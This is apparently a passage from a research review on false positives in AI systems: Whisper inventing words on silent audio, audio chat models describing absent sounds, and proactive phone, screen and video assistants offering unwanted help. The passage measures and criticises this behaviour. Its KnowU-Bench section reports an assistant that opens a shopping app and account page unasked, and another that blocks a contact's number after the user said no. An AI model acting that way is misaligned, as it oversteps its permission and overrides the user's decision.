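This repetition allows researchers to filter the transcripts afterwards. Barański and colleagues compiled a "bag of hallucinations" from phrases that had appeared more than four times and that a separate language model scored as unlikely in ordinary English. Their program first removes loops and then deletes any phrase in the bag. The second criterion helps keep real speech from being deleted, but it also excludes "thank you", the most common hallucination, from the bag.

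Such a filter is risky on its own because deleting every match would also remove things people really said. In Zolkepli's results, 53.6% of large-v3's outputs on real clips without speech exactly matched a phrase in a list of 40,891 known inventions, but so did roughly 18% to 22% of outputs on clips from the same source that contained speech.

Zolkepli's own benchmark, from September 2026, has 1,810 clips without speech: 42 of room tone, 600 of music and 1,168 of other sounds whose labels rule out a voice. It covers three OpenAI models and two versions that the company Mesolitica had fine-tuned (trained further) for Malay. These are the shares of clips for which each model wrote words:

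| Model | Room tone | Music | Other sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 85.7% | 98.7% | 98.8% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 61.9% | 97.0% | 89.9% |
| Whisper large-v3-turbo | 59.5% | 96.7% | 80.7% |
| Malaysian Whisper v2 | 35.7% | 69.7% | 76.0% |
| Malaysian Whisper turbo-v3 | 16.7% | 31.0% | 9.3% |

If a lone full stop counts as output, all three OpenAI models score 100% in every column. The room-tone column is the least precise because a single clip changes it by 2.4 percentage points. Some of the music may contain singing.

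The 89.9% for large-v3 is more than twice the rate that Barański and colleagues found, although both rates include only outputs with words or numbers. The most likely reason is that Barański and colleagues left Whisper's filter at its default settings, while Zolkepli seems to have run the models without it, since the three OpenAI models never returned an empty transcript. According to Zolkepli, vLLM, a popular program for running models on servers, doesn't offer the filter's settings, so the higher figure may be closer to what some companies get in practice.

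Whisper also invents words during pauses in ordinary speech. Zolkepli cites a 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues of more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection that includes people whose language is impaired, often after a stroke. About 1% of Whisper's transcripts contained whole invented phrases or sentences, and 38% of those were harmful in some way, such as by describing violence. Inventions were more common for speakers with longer pauses.

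### Remedies and what they cost in real speech

Any remedy has to be tested on speech too. The table gives results for Whisper large-v3 before and after five remedies. The word error rates are for the "clean" test set of LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobook recordings.

| Remedy | Clips with invented text | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Voice-activity detection (WhisperX) | 47.2% → 5.2% | 4.06% → 2.67% |
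| Calm-Whisper | 99.97% → 15.5% | 2.12% → 2.19% |
| Hallucination space projection, gated | 47.2% → 4.1% | 4.06% → 6.17% |
| Encoder steering | 86.9% → 27.3% | 2.11% → 3.70% |
| Fine-tuning with spoken phrases | 61.9% → 2.4% | 3.5% → 4.1% |

The voice-activity and projection rows are directly comparable because they come from the same paper and average results over the same three sets of sounds. The other rows use different clips and definitions.

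A voice-activity detector is a separate, usually small model that marks which parts of a recording contain speech, so that only those parts reach the recogniser. Barański and colleagues tested this on speech with other sounds added before it, after it or both. With no remedy, the word error rate was 104.8%; it can exceed 100% because there is no limit on inserted words. The Silero detector reduced it to 8.0%, while WebRTC, an older one, reduced it only to 68.3%. Removing loops and known phrases without a detector gave 17.1%, and combining this with Silero gave 6.5%. The team also reports that the phrase filter reduced "detected hallucinations" to zero, but this was bound to happen because they detected hallucinations by looking for those same loops and phrases.

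Detectors also make mistakes. Wang and colleagues report that Silero correctly classified only 61% of the clips in ESC-50, a set of environmental sounds, so it would pass on up to about 40% of similar noise as speech. Whisper's own filter may still catch some of that noise. In the comparison by Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, WhisperX, a transcription program with a built-in detector, wrote text for only 5.2% of the speechless clips and didn't reject any LibriSpeech recordings. Its word error rate was also lower than plain Whisper's, though other parts of WhisperX may have contributed.

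In **Calm-Whisper**, Wang and colleagues looked for the source of the problem in the decoder's attention heads, which determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. Each layer has 20 heads, and the team switched off the same-numbered head in every layer at once, testing each number in turn. Three contributed most to the hallucinations. Switching off all three reduced the hallucination rate on UrbanSound8K from 99.97% to 24.1%, but raised the word error rate from 2.12% to 3.57%. The team then kept the heads on and trained only those three on 105 hours of noise and music with empty transcripts, which gave the better result in the table. This also reduced the number of inventions longer than five tokens from 742 to 91.

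When the team trained the whole decoder in the same way, the hallucination rate dropped to 0.01% and the word error rate rose to 100%. A model that always returns nothing would also have a word error rate of 100%, because every spoken word would count as a deletion. The 15.5% figure for Calm-Whisper is probably a little optimistic, because the team used UrbanSound8K both to choose the heads and to test the result.

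**Hallucination space projection.** Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala change the decoder's activations while it runs and don't retrain anything. They first collect activations from two groups of speechless clips, those for which Whisper wrote text and those it correctly left empty. They subtract one group from the other and use singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main directions in a set of vectors, to extract the few directions in which the groups differ most. For large-v3 they use four directions in a single layer. During transcription, they remove the part of each activation that lies along those directions:

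h′ = h − α(hBᵀ)B

Here h is the original activation, the rows of B are the chosen directions, and α sets how much to remove (all of it, when α is 1). The removal mainly raises the no-speech probability, so Whisper's filter rejects more clips.

With the projection applied to every recording, Whisper invented text for fewer than 1% of speechless clips on average, but its word error rate on LibriSpeech rose to 12.95% and it discarded 10.5% of the speech recordings completely. The gated version, which first runs Whisper normally and applies the projection only if the no-speech probability is at least 0.05, discards 2.9% of the speech recordings. Compared with WhisperX, it invents text for about one fewer clip in a hundred, but its word error rate is more than twice as high. WhisperX's detector therefore looks like the better choice unless running a second model is impractical.

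The same paper tested the simplest remedy, rejecting clips at a lower no-speech probability. For the medium-sized Whisper, lowering the cut-off from 0.6 to 0.4 reduced the hallucination rate from 29.5% to 13.1% but raised the word error rate from 5.48% to 5.77%. The lower cut-off makes the system more cautious without improving its ability to tell speech from noise. For large-v3, lowering the cut-off to 0.5 had almost no effect.

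**Steering the encoder.** Aparin and colleagues adjust the encoder's activations before the decoder starts. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as many features, only a few of which are active at once, and shift the ten features that best predict invented words. Errors on English speech rise moderately, but on a set of Chinese recordings the character error rate rose from 9.3% to 59.9%. The autoencoder is partly responsible, since it had probably not been trained on Chinese speech and increased errors even without steering.

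Tests on English audiobooks are thus a poor guide to how much a remedy harms transcription. Zolkepli found the same problem with one of the Malay models. Its word error rate on LibriSpeech is 3.5%, the same as large-v3's, but its character error rate on a typical language in a set of 58 is about 105%, compared with 7.5% for large-v3.

The Malay turbo model, which was the least prone to inventing words in Zolkepli's benchmark, had non-speech audio in its training data. It also misses a lot of real speech. When a synthetic voice spoke phrases that Whisper tends to invent, the model recovered 41% of them, compared with 68% for the OpenAI model it was fine-tuned from.

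Zolkepli addressed this by adding recordings in which a voice says "thank you for watching" and similar phrases, so that the training data included cases where the words should be transcribed as well as cases where they should be left out. Zolkepli fine-tuned large-v3 in 33 configurations, each with and without 22,845 such recordings. Adding them reduced invented words on real speechless audio in 31 of the 33 pairs and improved the recovery of spoken phrases in 32.

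The best model wrote words for one of the 42 room-tone clips, down from 26, and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases, up from 69.8%. On 4,421 speechless clips from real recordings, it wrote words for 47.8%, down from 99.9%. The starting rate is high because Zolkepli collected these clips by looking for large-v3's failures. When trained without the spoken phrases, the same configuration wrote words for 15% of those clips but recovered only 51% of the phrases.

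The experiment doesn't show that these particular phrases are necessary. Adding them cut the share of training clips with an empty transcript from 77% to 47%, so adding any other speech might have helped too. Every fine-tuned model was also worse than the original across the 58 languages.

### Asking a chat model about sounds that aren't there

An audio-language model connects an audio encoder to a large language model so users can ask questions about a recording. For a recording without speech, a correct reply might be "nobody is speaking" or "I only hear static".

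Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HalluAudio*, built a test of 5,720 questions about speech, environmental sounds and music. Only 621 of the questions are negative inputs:

- 192 ask what the speaker says in a recording that contains only noise.
- 172 ask what the man or the woman says when nobody of that gender speaks.
- 257 ask whether the recording contains a sound picked at random that isn't in it.

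The rest are about things like word order, loudness and counting, where a wrong answer may just mean that the model misheard.

A program searches each answer for keywords and classifies it as yes, no, a number or a refusal. On the noise questions, ten of the eleven models scored below 9%, including GPT-4o-Audio with 6.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash with 2.1%. The other, Llama-Omni2, scored 99.9%. Some of the printed answers to one of these questions are clearly invented. GPT-4o-Audio produced a sentence about rising tuition costs, and MiMo-Audio produced "Thank you for watching!", as Whisper might also have done.

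These scores can't be read as false-positive rates of more than 90%, because the keyword program may well have missed good answers and credited bad ones. In the same example, Llama-Omni2 replied that it had no access to the recording, so its near-perfect score may come from refusing rather than from recognising noise. Step-Audio 2 correctly answered that there was white noise, yet scored only 1.6% on these questions overall. Another model's answer, "static", was not marked correct.

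The yes/no questions about absent sounds are easier to interpret. Accuracy ranged from 6.4% for Kimi-Audio to 98.2% for Qwen2.5-Omni. Kimi-Audio was right on 93.6% of the ordinary questions about whether a sound was present, which suggests that it answers yes to almost every question.

Soi, Segalini and colleagues (2026) criticise this kind of grading in *MISHAP-Bench*. Their human graders re-graded 1,000 responses to *HalluAudio* questions and found far fewer hallucinations than the original program had. The program had counted models as hallucinating when they expressed uncertainty or corrected a false assumption in the question.

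Their own benchmark has 12,000 open-ended questions about 3,000 clips, all written to lead a model to invent something. Half the questions concern outside facts, such as the contents of a book that doesn't exist. Among those about the audio itself, the "absent premise" questions are the true negatives. They ask for details of a sound that never occurs, such as how many times a cat meows in a recording of a doorbell. Other questions change a detail of a real sound or deny that it is there, so the clip does contain something to report.

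A judge model, Qwen3.8-27B, decides whether each response makes an unsupported claim. It gets the question, the response, a rubric for that question, and a written description of the clip, but not the audio. Its verdicts matched human ones 90.1% of the time, about four points less often than people matched each other. Agreement may be lower on new responses, because the team had refined the rubrics and the judge's instructions on the same human labels. The judge could also penalise a model for correctly reporting a sound that the description leaves out.

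On the absent-premise questions, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest error rate, inventing something 34.8% of the time. The other nine models ranged from 48.5% to 90.9%. MiMo-Audio did worst, although it had correctly answered 95.3% of the yes/no questions about absent sounds in *HalluAudio*. The two tests use different clips and grading, but the contrast suggests that the form of the question matters a great deal. A model may say there is no cat when asked directly, but still count the meows when the question assumes there is one.

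Soi and colleagues also tried four ways of reducing invention without retraining. The most successful, audio-aware decoding, runs the model with and without the recording and lowers the scores of words that the model also predicts without it. On the absent-premise questions, this reduced invention in all eight models they tested, for example from 90.9% to 71.9% for MiMo-Audio and from 70.1% to 48.4% for Qwen3-Omni.

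Unlike Zolkepli's benchmark, *MISHAP-Bench* has no score for useful answers to compare with these reductions. The judge accepts "I can't tell" as a grounded response, so a model that gave this answer to all 12,000 questions would have a hallucination rate of zero. Qwen2.5-Omni, which has the lowest overall rate at 36.1%, declined to answer about three-quarters of the outside-fact questions that accompanied speech and environmental sounds.

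## Inventing a task: screen activity with no goal behind it

People rarely disagree about whether a recording contains speech, but it is much harder to judge whether someone scrolling through a shopping app wants help. A proactive assistant, which offers help before the user asks, must constantly make that judgement, and its typical false positive is proposing a task that nobody wants done.

Researchers studied this problem with text before they added screenshots. In the benchmark from *Proactive Agent* (2024), a model gets a log of the user's activity and may propose a task. GPT-4o and similar models usually offered help when the user needed it, but they also offered help when the user didn't. According to figures reprinted in *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (2026), GPT-4o had a recall of 98% and a precision of 48%, so a judge model rejected slightly more than half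 of its proposals.

In March 2026, Chai and colleagues extended the problem to screen activity with PIRA-Bench, in which the assistant predicts the user's next tasks from screenshots. If the user is chatting with a friend about a weekend meal, the correct tasks might be to book a table at the restaurant they mentioned, set a reminder and add the meal to the calendar.

### Recordings, profiles and noise

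PIRA-Bench has 100 recordings of phone and computer use (the paper calls them trajectories), averaging about 32 screenshots each. Each recording is paired with three user profiles, which makes 300 combinations. Many recordings mix several activities. For example, a user might switch back and forth between the chat about the meal and some course materials, and the correct list would then contain tasks from both.

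Chai and colleagues also inserted noise frames into every recording. These are screenshots of idle screens, irrelevant app switches and aimless browsing. Recordings that contain only noise frames are negative inputs, and so are recordings where the profile rules out every task.

The answer key contains the tasks that at least two of the three annotators named. A judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, compares the assistant's list with this key. It matches tasks by meaning, so "reserve a table for two" can count as "book dinner for two", and it checks that each task suits the profile. The paper doesn't report how often the judge agreed with human graders, which would be useful to know, particularly since one of the tested models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, comes from the same company as the judge.

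### How the score treats an invented task

The score has one part for positive inputs and one for negative inputs. On positive inputs, Chai and colleagues calculate F1 for each recording and then average the results. This average can be lower than both average precision and average recall. Suppose a model has 100% precision and 20% recall on one recording, and the reverse on another. Precision and recall both average 60%, but F1 averages only 33%.

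On negative inputs, the paper counts invented tasks. The False Positive Score, or FPS, is the mean number of invented tasks per negative input. It has no upper limit, so a formula converts it to a value between 0 and 1:

noise score = 1 / (1 + ln(1 + FPS))

final score = average F1 × noise score

(The paper's name for the noise score is FPSnorm.) Because of the logarithm, the first invention costs far more than any later one:

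| Invented tasks per negative input | Noise score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 59.1% |
| 2 | 47.7% |
| 4 | 38.3% |
| 8 | 31.3% |
| 100 | 17.8% |

The first invention per negative input lowers the noise score by 41 points, the second by another 11, and the eighth by only about one. Chai and colleagues chose this curve to penalise the first inventions strictly without pushing moderately noisy models close to zero. It does separate weak models in a ranking, but it also makes large differences look small. An assistant that interrupts an idle user eight times is much more annoying than one that does so four times, but their noise scores differ by only seven points.

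FPS also isn't a false-positive rate. A model that invents one task on every negative input has an FPS of 1 and a false-positive rate of 100%. A model that invents eight tasks on one in eight negative inputs, and none on the others, has the same FPS but a false-positive rate of 12.5%.

Because the two parts are multiplied, a model that never proposes anything has an F1 of zero and therefore a final score of zero. A model that constantly proposes tasks loses most of its score but not all of it. Other benchmarks combine the two parts differently, and some penalize constant proposals more heavily.

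### A framework with an explicit way to do nothing

Chai and colleagues tested four models in two set-ups. In the simpler one, which they call naive, the model gets ten screenshots at a time and has to hold back its predictions until the last of them. The other is the paper's own Proactive Intent Recommendation Framework, or PIRF. It keeps a memory of the user's profile and of the tasks the model has inferred so far, together with the ten most recent screenshots. At every new screenshot, the model has to choose one of four actions:

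- CREATE starts a new task in memory.
- RESUME returns to a task that the user had left.
- UPDATE refines the current task as the screen reveals more.
- IDLE records that the screen shows nothing relevant, such as a home screen or aimless scrolling.

At each step, the model also checks whether the user has changed or abandoned any task in memory, and deletes it if so. Otherwise, old tasks would stay in memory and end up in the final list.

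IDLE makes silence an ordinary answer that the model can pick from a menu. These are the results, in per cent except for the last column, which follows from the noise score by solving the formula for FPS:

| Set-up | Model | Precision | Recall | Average F1 | Noise score | Final score | Invented tasks per negative input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.57 | 69.97 | 45.08 | 49.61 | 22.36 | 1.8 |
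| Naive | GPT-5.2 | 31.95 | 83.37 | 40.75 | 31.31 | 12.76 | 8.0 |
| Naive | Qwen3.5-Plus | 40.47 | 69.36 | 46.58 | 45.46 | 21.18 | 2.3 |
| Naive | Seed-1.8 | 43.53 | 68.74 | 47.68 | 48.85 | 23.29 | 1.8 |
| PIRF | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.05 | 78.97 | 56.58 | 45.39 | 25.68 | 2.3 |
| PIRF | GPT-5.2 | 50.52 | 84.54 | 54.68 | 43.90 | 24.00 | 2.6 |
| PIRF | Qwen3.5-Plus | 42.07 | 70.21 | 49.87 | 47.60 | 23.73 | 2.0 |
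| PIRF | Seed-1.8 | 51.82 | 72.67 | 55.71 | 50.36 | 28.05 | 1.7 |
| – | Human testers | 98.76 | 89.67 | 93.89 | 96.23 | 90.35 | 0.04 |

The models find most of the real tasks. GPT-5.2's recall is only about five points below that of the human testers. The big difference is in restraint. The testers invented about one task per 25 negative inputs, while GPT-5.2 in the naive set-up invented about eight on each. (The testers also took 15 to 20 times as long as the models.)

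The paper describes Seed-1.8, the winner, as a conservative agent that rarely hallucinates during noise. Seed-1.8 is conservative compared with the other models, but "rarely" is hard to accept because solving for FPS shows that it still invented about 1.7 tasks per negative input, roughly 40 times as many as the testers.

PIRF improved the final score of all four models. For GPT-5.2, it also cut the number of invented tasks by two-thirds without reducing recall. But Gemini 3.1 Pro's noise score fell from 49.61% to 45.39% because it invented about a third more tasks on negative inputs with PIRF than without it. Its final score still rose because its F1 improved by more than 11 points. If it had kept its original noise score, it would have tied with Seed-1.8 for first place.

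One possible reason a model can invent more tasks under PIRF, even though it has an explicit option to do nothing, is that it has to make a decision at every screenshot and so has many more chances to go wrong. A model that wrongly chose CREATE on just 5% of idle screens would start about 1.6 tasks over a recording of 32 screenshots. Chai and colleagues didn't test PIRF without IDLE or without deletion, so it isn't clear which part helped GPT-5.2 so much.

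### Taking the noise frames out

To see how much damage the noise does, Chai and colleagues removed the noise frames from the positive recordings by hand and ran PIRF again:

| Model | Precision without noise | Precision with noise | Recall without noise | Recall with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.28 | 53.05 | 74.44 | 78.97 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.23 | 50.52 | 83.57 | 84.54 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 81.78 | 42.07 | 72.62 | 70.21 |
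| Seed-1.8 | 83.34 | 51.82 | 71.86 | 72.67 |

Precision falls sharply for every model, while recall changes by less than five points. Adding noise raised GPT-5.2's wrong proposals from roughly one to about ten for every ten right ones. The models can evidently read the screens and work out what a user wants when every screenshot is relevant, but they have much more trouble recognising that a screenshot is irrelevant.

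Chai and colleagues suggest that clutter makes the strongest models lower their thresholds, though extra screens would also give a model with a fixed threshold more chances to make mistakes. The noise may also be unusually hard, because a product page that a researcher inserted at random can look just like one the user opened to buy something. The model has to infer from the surrounding screenshots that there was no goal.

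### Problems with the score and the answer key

Noise lowers the final score twice, by reducing precision, and therefore F1, on positive recordings and by reducing the noise score on negative inputs. For GPT-5.2 with PIRF, noise frames reduce F1 from 84.46% to 54.68%, and multiplying by the noise score gives a final score of 24.00%. The two parts use different inputs, so no single error counts twice, but a model that tends to propose too much loses points in both. Recall and precision without noise are therefore better measures of how well an assistant understands its user, since the final score mostly reflects how well it avoids unnecessary proposals.

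The noise score may also be imprecise. The paper says only that "a portion" of the recordings are pure noise, yet these recordings determine one of the two factors in the final score. If there were just ten of them, inventing 20 tasks on a single one would raise a model's FPS by 2. For Seed-1.8, that would cut the noise score from about 50% to 39%, a drop larger than the gap between any two models with PIRF. The paper gives no confidence intervals, and the order of the four models could easily change with a different set of idle recordings.

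A proposal outside the answer key may not be a mistake. If only one of the three annotators names a task, the key excludes it, and an assistant that proposes it gets a false positive. The human testers' precision of almost 99% shows that people rarely name tasks outside the consensus, but it reflects only what people think of by themselves. Users might welcome an offer that they would never have written down.

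*ProAgent* (2025) reports that some of its assistant's false positives were offers to compare prices while the user was browsing products. The paper argues that users hadn't marked every moment when help would be useful, and might still find such offers reasonable when they saw them.

The obvious way around the problem is to ask people whether the model's actual proposals are acceptable. *HALO* does this with 20 experts, who judged 8,000 responses from ten models. The models receive events from apps such as email, calendar and chat, not screenshots. At each point in a scenario, they can look up more information before they either respond or do nothing.

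The experts rejected 3,575 of the responses. In 61.2% of these, the assistant had stepped in too early or gone further than the evidence or its authority allowed. Early responses were almost three times as common as late ones. Overeager assistance thus remains the main problem even when people can accept proposals that nobody listed in advance, so a narrow answer key is unlikely to explain most of the false positives in PIRA-Bench.

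This evidence has limits too. Only one expert judged each response, on behalf of a fictional user. Each scenario also contains a real need, so the negative inputs are mostly moments when it is too early or too late to help, rather than stretches of aimless activity.

The results in *HALO* also suggest that some newer models are more restrained. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was also in PIRA-Bench, did nothing in 3.9% of its responses, and the experts accepted 55.8% of its responses overall. The newer Gemini 3.8 Flash did nothing in 30.1% and had the highest acceptance rate, 72.9%. Claude Opus 5.5 had the second-highest acceptance rate and was similarly restrained. Seven of the other eight models did nothing in 5% of responses or fewer. The exception was the small Qwen3.5-9B, which did nothing about a fifth of the time, but was wrong to do so in almost half of those cases, compared with about a quarter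 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

### Suggesting a routine at the wrong time

An assistant can also look for patterns in what the user did on other days. *PersonalAlign* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this with about two months of phone records from 91 people. The model gets the time, the user's situation (such as at home or commuting) and a written history of the user's past actions, but no screenshot, so this part of the benchmark tests the decision to speak up, but not vision.

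The test consists of 315 situations. In the 215 positive ones, the user carried out an established routine, such as checking the weather, setting an alarm or signing in to an app. A rule that always offers a suggestion has an F1 of 81.1% on this test. Recall is the share of positive situations in which the model made any suggestion, whether or not it was the right one.

| Model | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 |
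|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 78.6% | 62% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 57% | 76.2% |
| GLM-4.5V | 96.7% | 94% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 97.2% | 94% | 80.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 99.1% | 97% | 81.1% |
| GUI-Owl | 57.2% | 31% | 66.7% |

F1 is almost useless here. UI-TARS-1.5 has the highest F1 even though it offered a suggestion at nearly every moment. GUI-Owl has the lowest F1 and by far the lowest false-positive rate. QwenVL-Max was slightly more likely to suggest something when nothing was due (98%) than when a routine was due (97.2%).

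GUI-Owl isn't a good assistant either. It missed more than 40% of the routines, and a judge model scored its suggestions at 12.2% for matching what the user wanted, compared with 32.0% for GPT-5.1.

These figures may not be directly comparable with those from other benchmarks, because the denominator of the "false-alarm" rate can differ. Lyu and colleagues define the rate as the share of negative inputs on which the model suggests something. The older benchmark, where GPT-4o had a precision of 48%, defines it as the share of suggestions that the judge rejects, or 100% minus precision. GPT-5.1 has a false-alarm rate of 62% under the first definition and would have a rate of about 27% under the second.

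Lyu and colleagues then built HIM-Agent, a system that organises the history before passing it to GPT-5.1. It groups similar records and passes on only the groups that recur often, at consistent times and in consistent situations. The false-positive rate fell from 62% to 49%, while recall rose from 78.3% to 81.4%. When they kept the groups but removed the consistency filter, the false-positive rate rose to nearly 70%, higher than with a plain list of recent activity. This is apparently because a longer list of things the user sometimes does gives the model more to suggest.

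### Deciding whether to speak before deciding what to say

Even with a filtered history, the language model still has to decide whether a routine is due now. Zhang and colleagues took that decision away from it. Their program looks for past records of a routine in the user's current situation and adds them up, giving each one less weight the further its time of day is from the present:

support = sum of exp(−d² / 2σ²) over matching records

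Here d is the difference in hours and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off. For the user who orders coffee at home every morning, the support is high at 8 a.m. at home but zero on the commute, because none of the records come from the commute. If no routine has enough support, the program stays silent and does not let the language model make a suggestion.

Zhang and colleagues reran the test from *PersonalAlign* with four open models. With MAI-UI-8B, three ordinary ways of supplying the history led to the same decisions as always suggesting something. With Qwen3-VL-8B, the reported precision and balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of negative inputs handled correctly) imply a false-positive rate of about 71% for HIM-Agent and 36% for the new program. Recall fell from about 88% to 80%. For most users, the reduction in false positives is worth the lower recall, although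 an assistant that interrupts in about a third of the cases where it should stay silent is still a nuisance.

This program only works for routines, because a need that arises for the first time has no history. In *Perceive Before Reasoning*, Ding, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained a more general gate for ProactiveMobile, a benchmark of phone use. A small network takes the screenshots, the user's profile and the state of the phone, and estimates the probability that a recommendation is warranted. A larger model runs only if this probability is above a set threshold, and it either produces a recommendation or returns none.

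Compared with the benchmark's baseline, false triggers (recommendations where none was called for) fell from 13.76% to 7.21%, and the success rate rose from 20.82% to 41.15%. Expected computation fell by 69.3%, partly because the larger model doesn't run when the gate is closed. These improvements can't all be attributed to the gate, because Ding and colleagues also trained the larger model, rewarding it for staying silent when appropriate and penalizing it for mistimed interventions. They trained both parts on the same benchmark's training data.

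*Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* reports that, on text logs, a separate triggering and routing component reduced the share of rejected suggestions from 61.8% to 42.7% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, while recall fell by less than two points. Together with Gemini 3.1 Pro's results in PIRF, this suggests that an explicit option to stay silent isn't always enough if the same model also has to come up with the tasks.

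### When the assistant acts on an invented task

In most of these tests, a false positive is only a suggestion, which the user can ignore. *HALO* also lets the assistant carry out actions with real effects in its simulated apps, and it did so in about 16% of responses. *KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lets the assistant operate a simulated Android phone. In 64 of its tasks, the assistant gets no instruction, only the user's past activity, the time, the place and the current screen. It can carry out a task, ask for permission or leave the phone alone. A language model plays the user and answers any questions.

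The simulated users are a researcher, a developer, a student and a grandmother. Each situation appears once per user, and the right decision depends on that user's habits. For example, the grandmother usually checks the Beijing weather at home in the morning, so an assistant that does nothing at 8:10 a.m. has missed a real signal.

Chen and colleagues report three separate rates: how often the assistant acts when it should, how often it stays silent when it should, and how often it stops after the user says no. Qwen3.5-397B had the best rate of staying silent, 73.7%, but it still intervened in about a quarter of the cases where it should have left the phone alone. It also acted in only 31.8% of the cases that called for action. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted in 70.8% of those cases and did best on the 64 tasks overall.

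Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rates imply that it failed about 20 of these tasks. Chen and colleagues reviewed the failures by hand and classed 60% as unwarranted interventions, which would be about 12 tasks. In another 20%, the assistant should have acted and didn't. Trouble operating the phone accounted for only 15%.

In one case, nothing in the context called for help, but the assistant inferred that the user wanted to shop. It opened a shopping app and then the user's account page without asking. A rule that the assistant must always ask first would have prevented this, but asking doesn't help if the assistant disregards the answer. In another case, the user received a text that said "Hi, this is Bob, my new number." The assistant asked whether to act on it, and the user said no. The assistant then classified the message as spam and blocked Bob's number.

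## False positives in live video and how to count them over time

In PIRA-Bench, an assistant that decides at every screenshot makes about 32 decisions per recording. A video assistant that decides every second makes 120 in two minutes. If nothing relevant happens in that time, it has to get all 120 right to avoid a false positive.

The share of clips with at least one false positive depends heavily on clip length. Suppose a model wrongly speaks in 1% of quiet seconds and its mistakes are independent. About 10% of quiet ten-second clips (1 − 0.99^10) would then contain a false positive, compared with about 70% of quiet two-minute clips (1 − 0.99^120), even though the model produces 0.6 false positives per minute in both cases. The difference is usually smaller in practice because real mistakes tend to cluster, since whatever triggered one is often still in view a second later. Even so, a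 per-clip false-positive rate is hard to interpret without the length of the clips.

Timing also complicates the count. "The water is boiling" is premature while the pot simmers, correct when the water boils, and redundant if the assistant repeats it ten seconds later. The repeated remark is true, but the user doesn't want to hear it. Testers therefore also need a way to count unwanted remarks in videos where there was something to report.

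### Per clip, per minute or per episode

Suppose a tester runs two systems on ten silent two-minute clips, 20 minutes in total. System A raises 12 false alarms in one clip and none in the others. System B raises one false alarm in each of six clips.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Clips with a false positive | 1 of 10 (10%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| False positives per minute | 12 / 20 = 0.6 | 6 / 20 = 0.3 |

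A looks six times better than B per clip, but B looks twice as good as A per minute. The rate per clip is more useful for estimating how often a user gets through a session undisturbed, and the rate per minute for estimating how many alarms someone must handle over a long shift.

The tester could also merge alarms that have the same cause. If A's 12 alarms were all about the same shadow on a wall, they might count as one episode, giving A one episode and B six. That seems fair for measuring how often the system misjudges a scene, but it doesn't reflect that the user heard 12 alarms.

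### Premature, on time or redundant

*InteractionBench*, by Song and colleagues, has the most detailed rules for telling these cases apart. It contains 1,060 questions and standing instructions about 812 videos, which last 159 seconds on average. Of these items, 991 have at least one event to report, with 3,693 events in total. In the other 69, the negative streams, the event never happens.

For each event, annotators marked the earliest moment at which a viewer could know the answer from the video so far. A response window opens one second before that moment and closes when the next event's window opens, or at the end of the video. The first reply in a window counts as the response to that event, whatever it says. Any further replies in the window are redundant, and replies before the first window are premature. Both kinds are violations. There are two scores for behaviour:

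timing accuracy = 100 × average over events of max(0, 1 − delay / 5 seconds)

silence compliance = 100 × max(0, 1 − violations / events)

A system gets no timing credit for an event it misses. Silence compliance divides by the number of events and does not account for video length, so for the same number of events, a system is allowed as many unwanted remarks in a 15-second video as in a 15-minute one.

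In one item, the user asks to be told when the traffic light for their lane turns green, which happens four times. Qwen3-VL-8B replied 104 times. Five replies were premature, four were the first in their windows, and 95 were redundant. The premature and redundant replies add up to 100 violations for four events, so its silence compliance is zero. JoyAI-VL, a system built for live video, replied three times, with one premature reply, one that was the first in its window, and one redundant reply. Its silence compliance is 1 − 2/4, or 50%, but it missed three of the four green lights, so its timing accuracy can't be above 25%.

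The overall score for such an item is the average of content accuracy and the harmonic mean of timing accuracy and silence compliance. Both systems always gave the right answer, so both have a content accuracy of 100. Qwen3-VL-8B gets 50 overall because one of its other two scores is zero, which makes the harmonic mean zero. JoyAI-VL gets between 50 and 67, depending on how quickly it responded to the one green light it announced. JoyAI-VL therefore scores at least as high as Qwen3-VL-8B, even though it missed three green lights and Qwen3-VL-8B announced all four.

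A driver might agree with that ranking after the fiftieth repetition. But the example also shows that a system that answers correctly keeps half the marks on such an item no matter how much it talks. The scripted policy that always speaks gets zero in this benchmark only because its answers are also wrong.

### Good timing and poor restraint

Most of the models that Song and colleagues tested weren't designed for live video. A small program, the polling adapter, shows them the latest frames once per second and asks whether to speak. These are some of the results:

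| System | Timing accuracy | Silence compliance | Premature replies per event | Redundant replies per event | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human volunteers | 63.5 | 74.7 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, polled | 77.8 | 10.9 | 4.45 | 14.83 | 34.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, polled | 82.9 | 17.6 | 3.32 | 9.26 | 44.6 |
| JoyAI-VL | 66.8 | 29.2 | 2.83 | 8.04 | 33.8 |
| VideoLLM-online | 33.6 | 47.9 | 1.70 | 3.58 | 14.5 |
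| GPT-5.6 Sol agent | 68.6 | 60.0 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 59.1 |

(The Claude and GPT rows come from a smaller set of items.)

The volunteers watched each video at normal speed and pressed a key when they had something to report. They were slower than the polled models but made about one unwanted remark for every four events, compared with about 19 per event for Qwen3-VL-8B. For talkative systems, the count of unwanted remarks per event is more informative than silence compliance, which can't go below zero and was zero for the polled models on 72% to 97% of the positive items.

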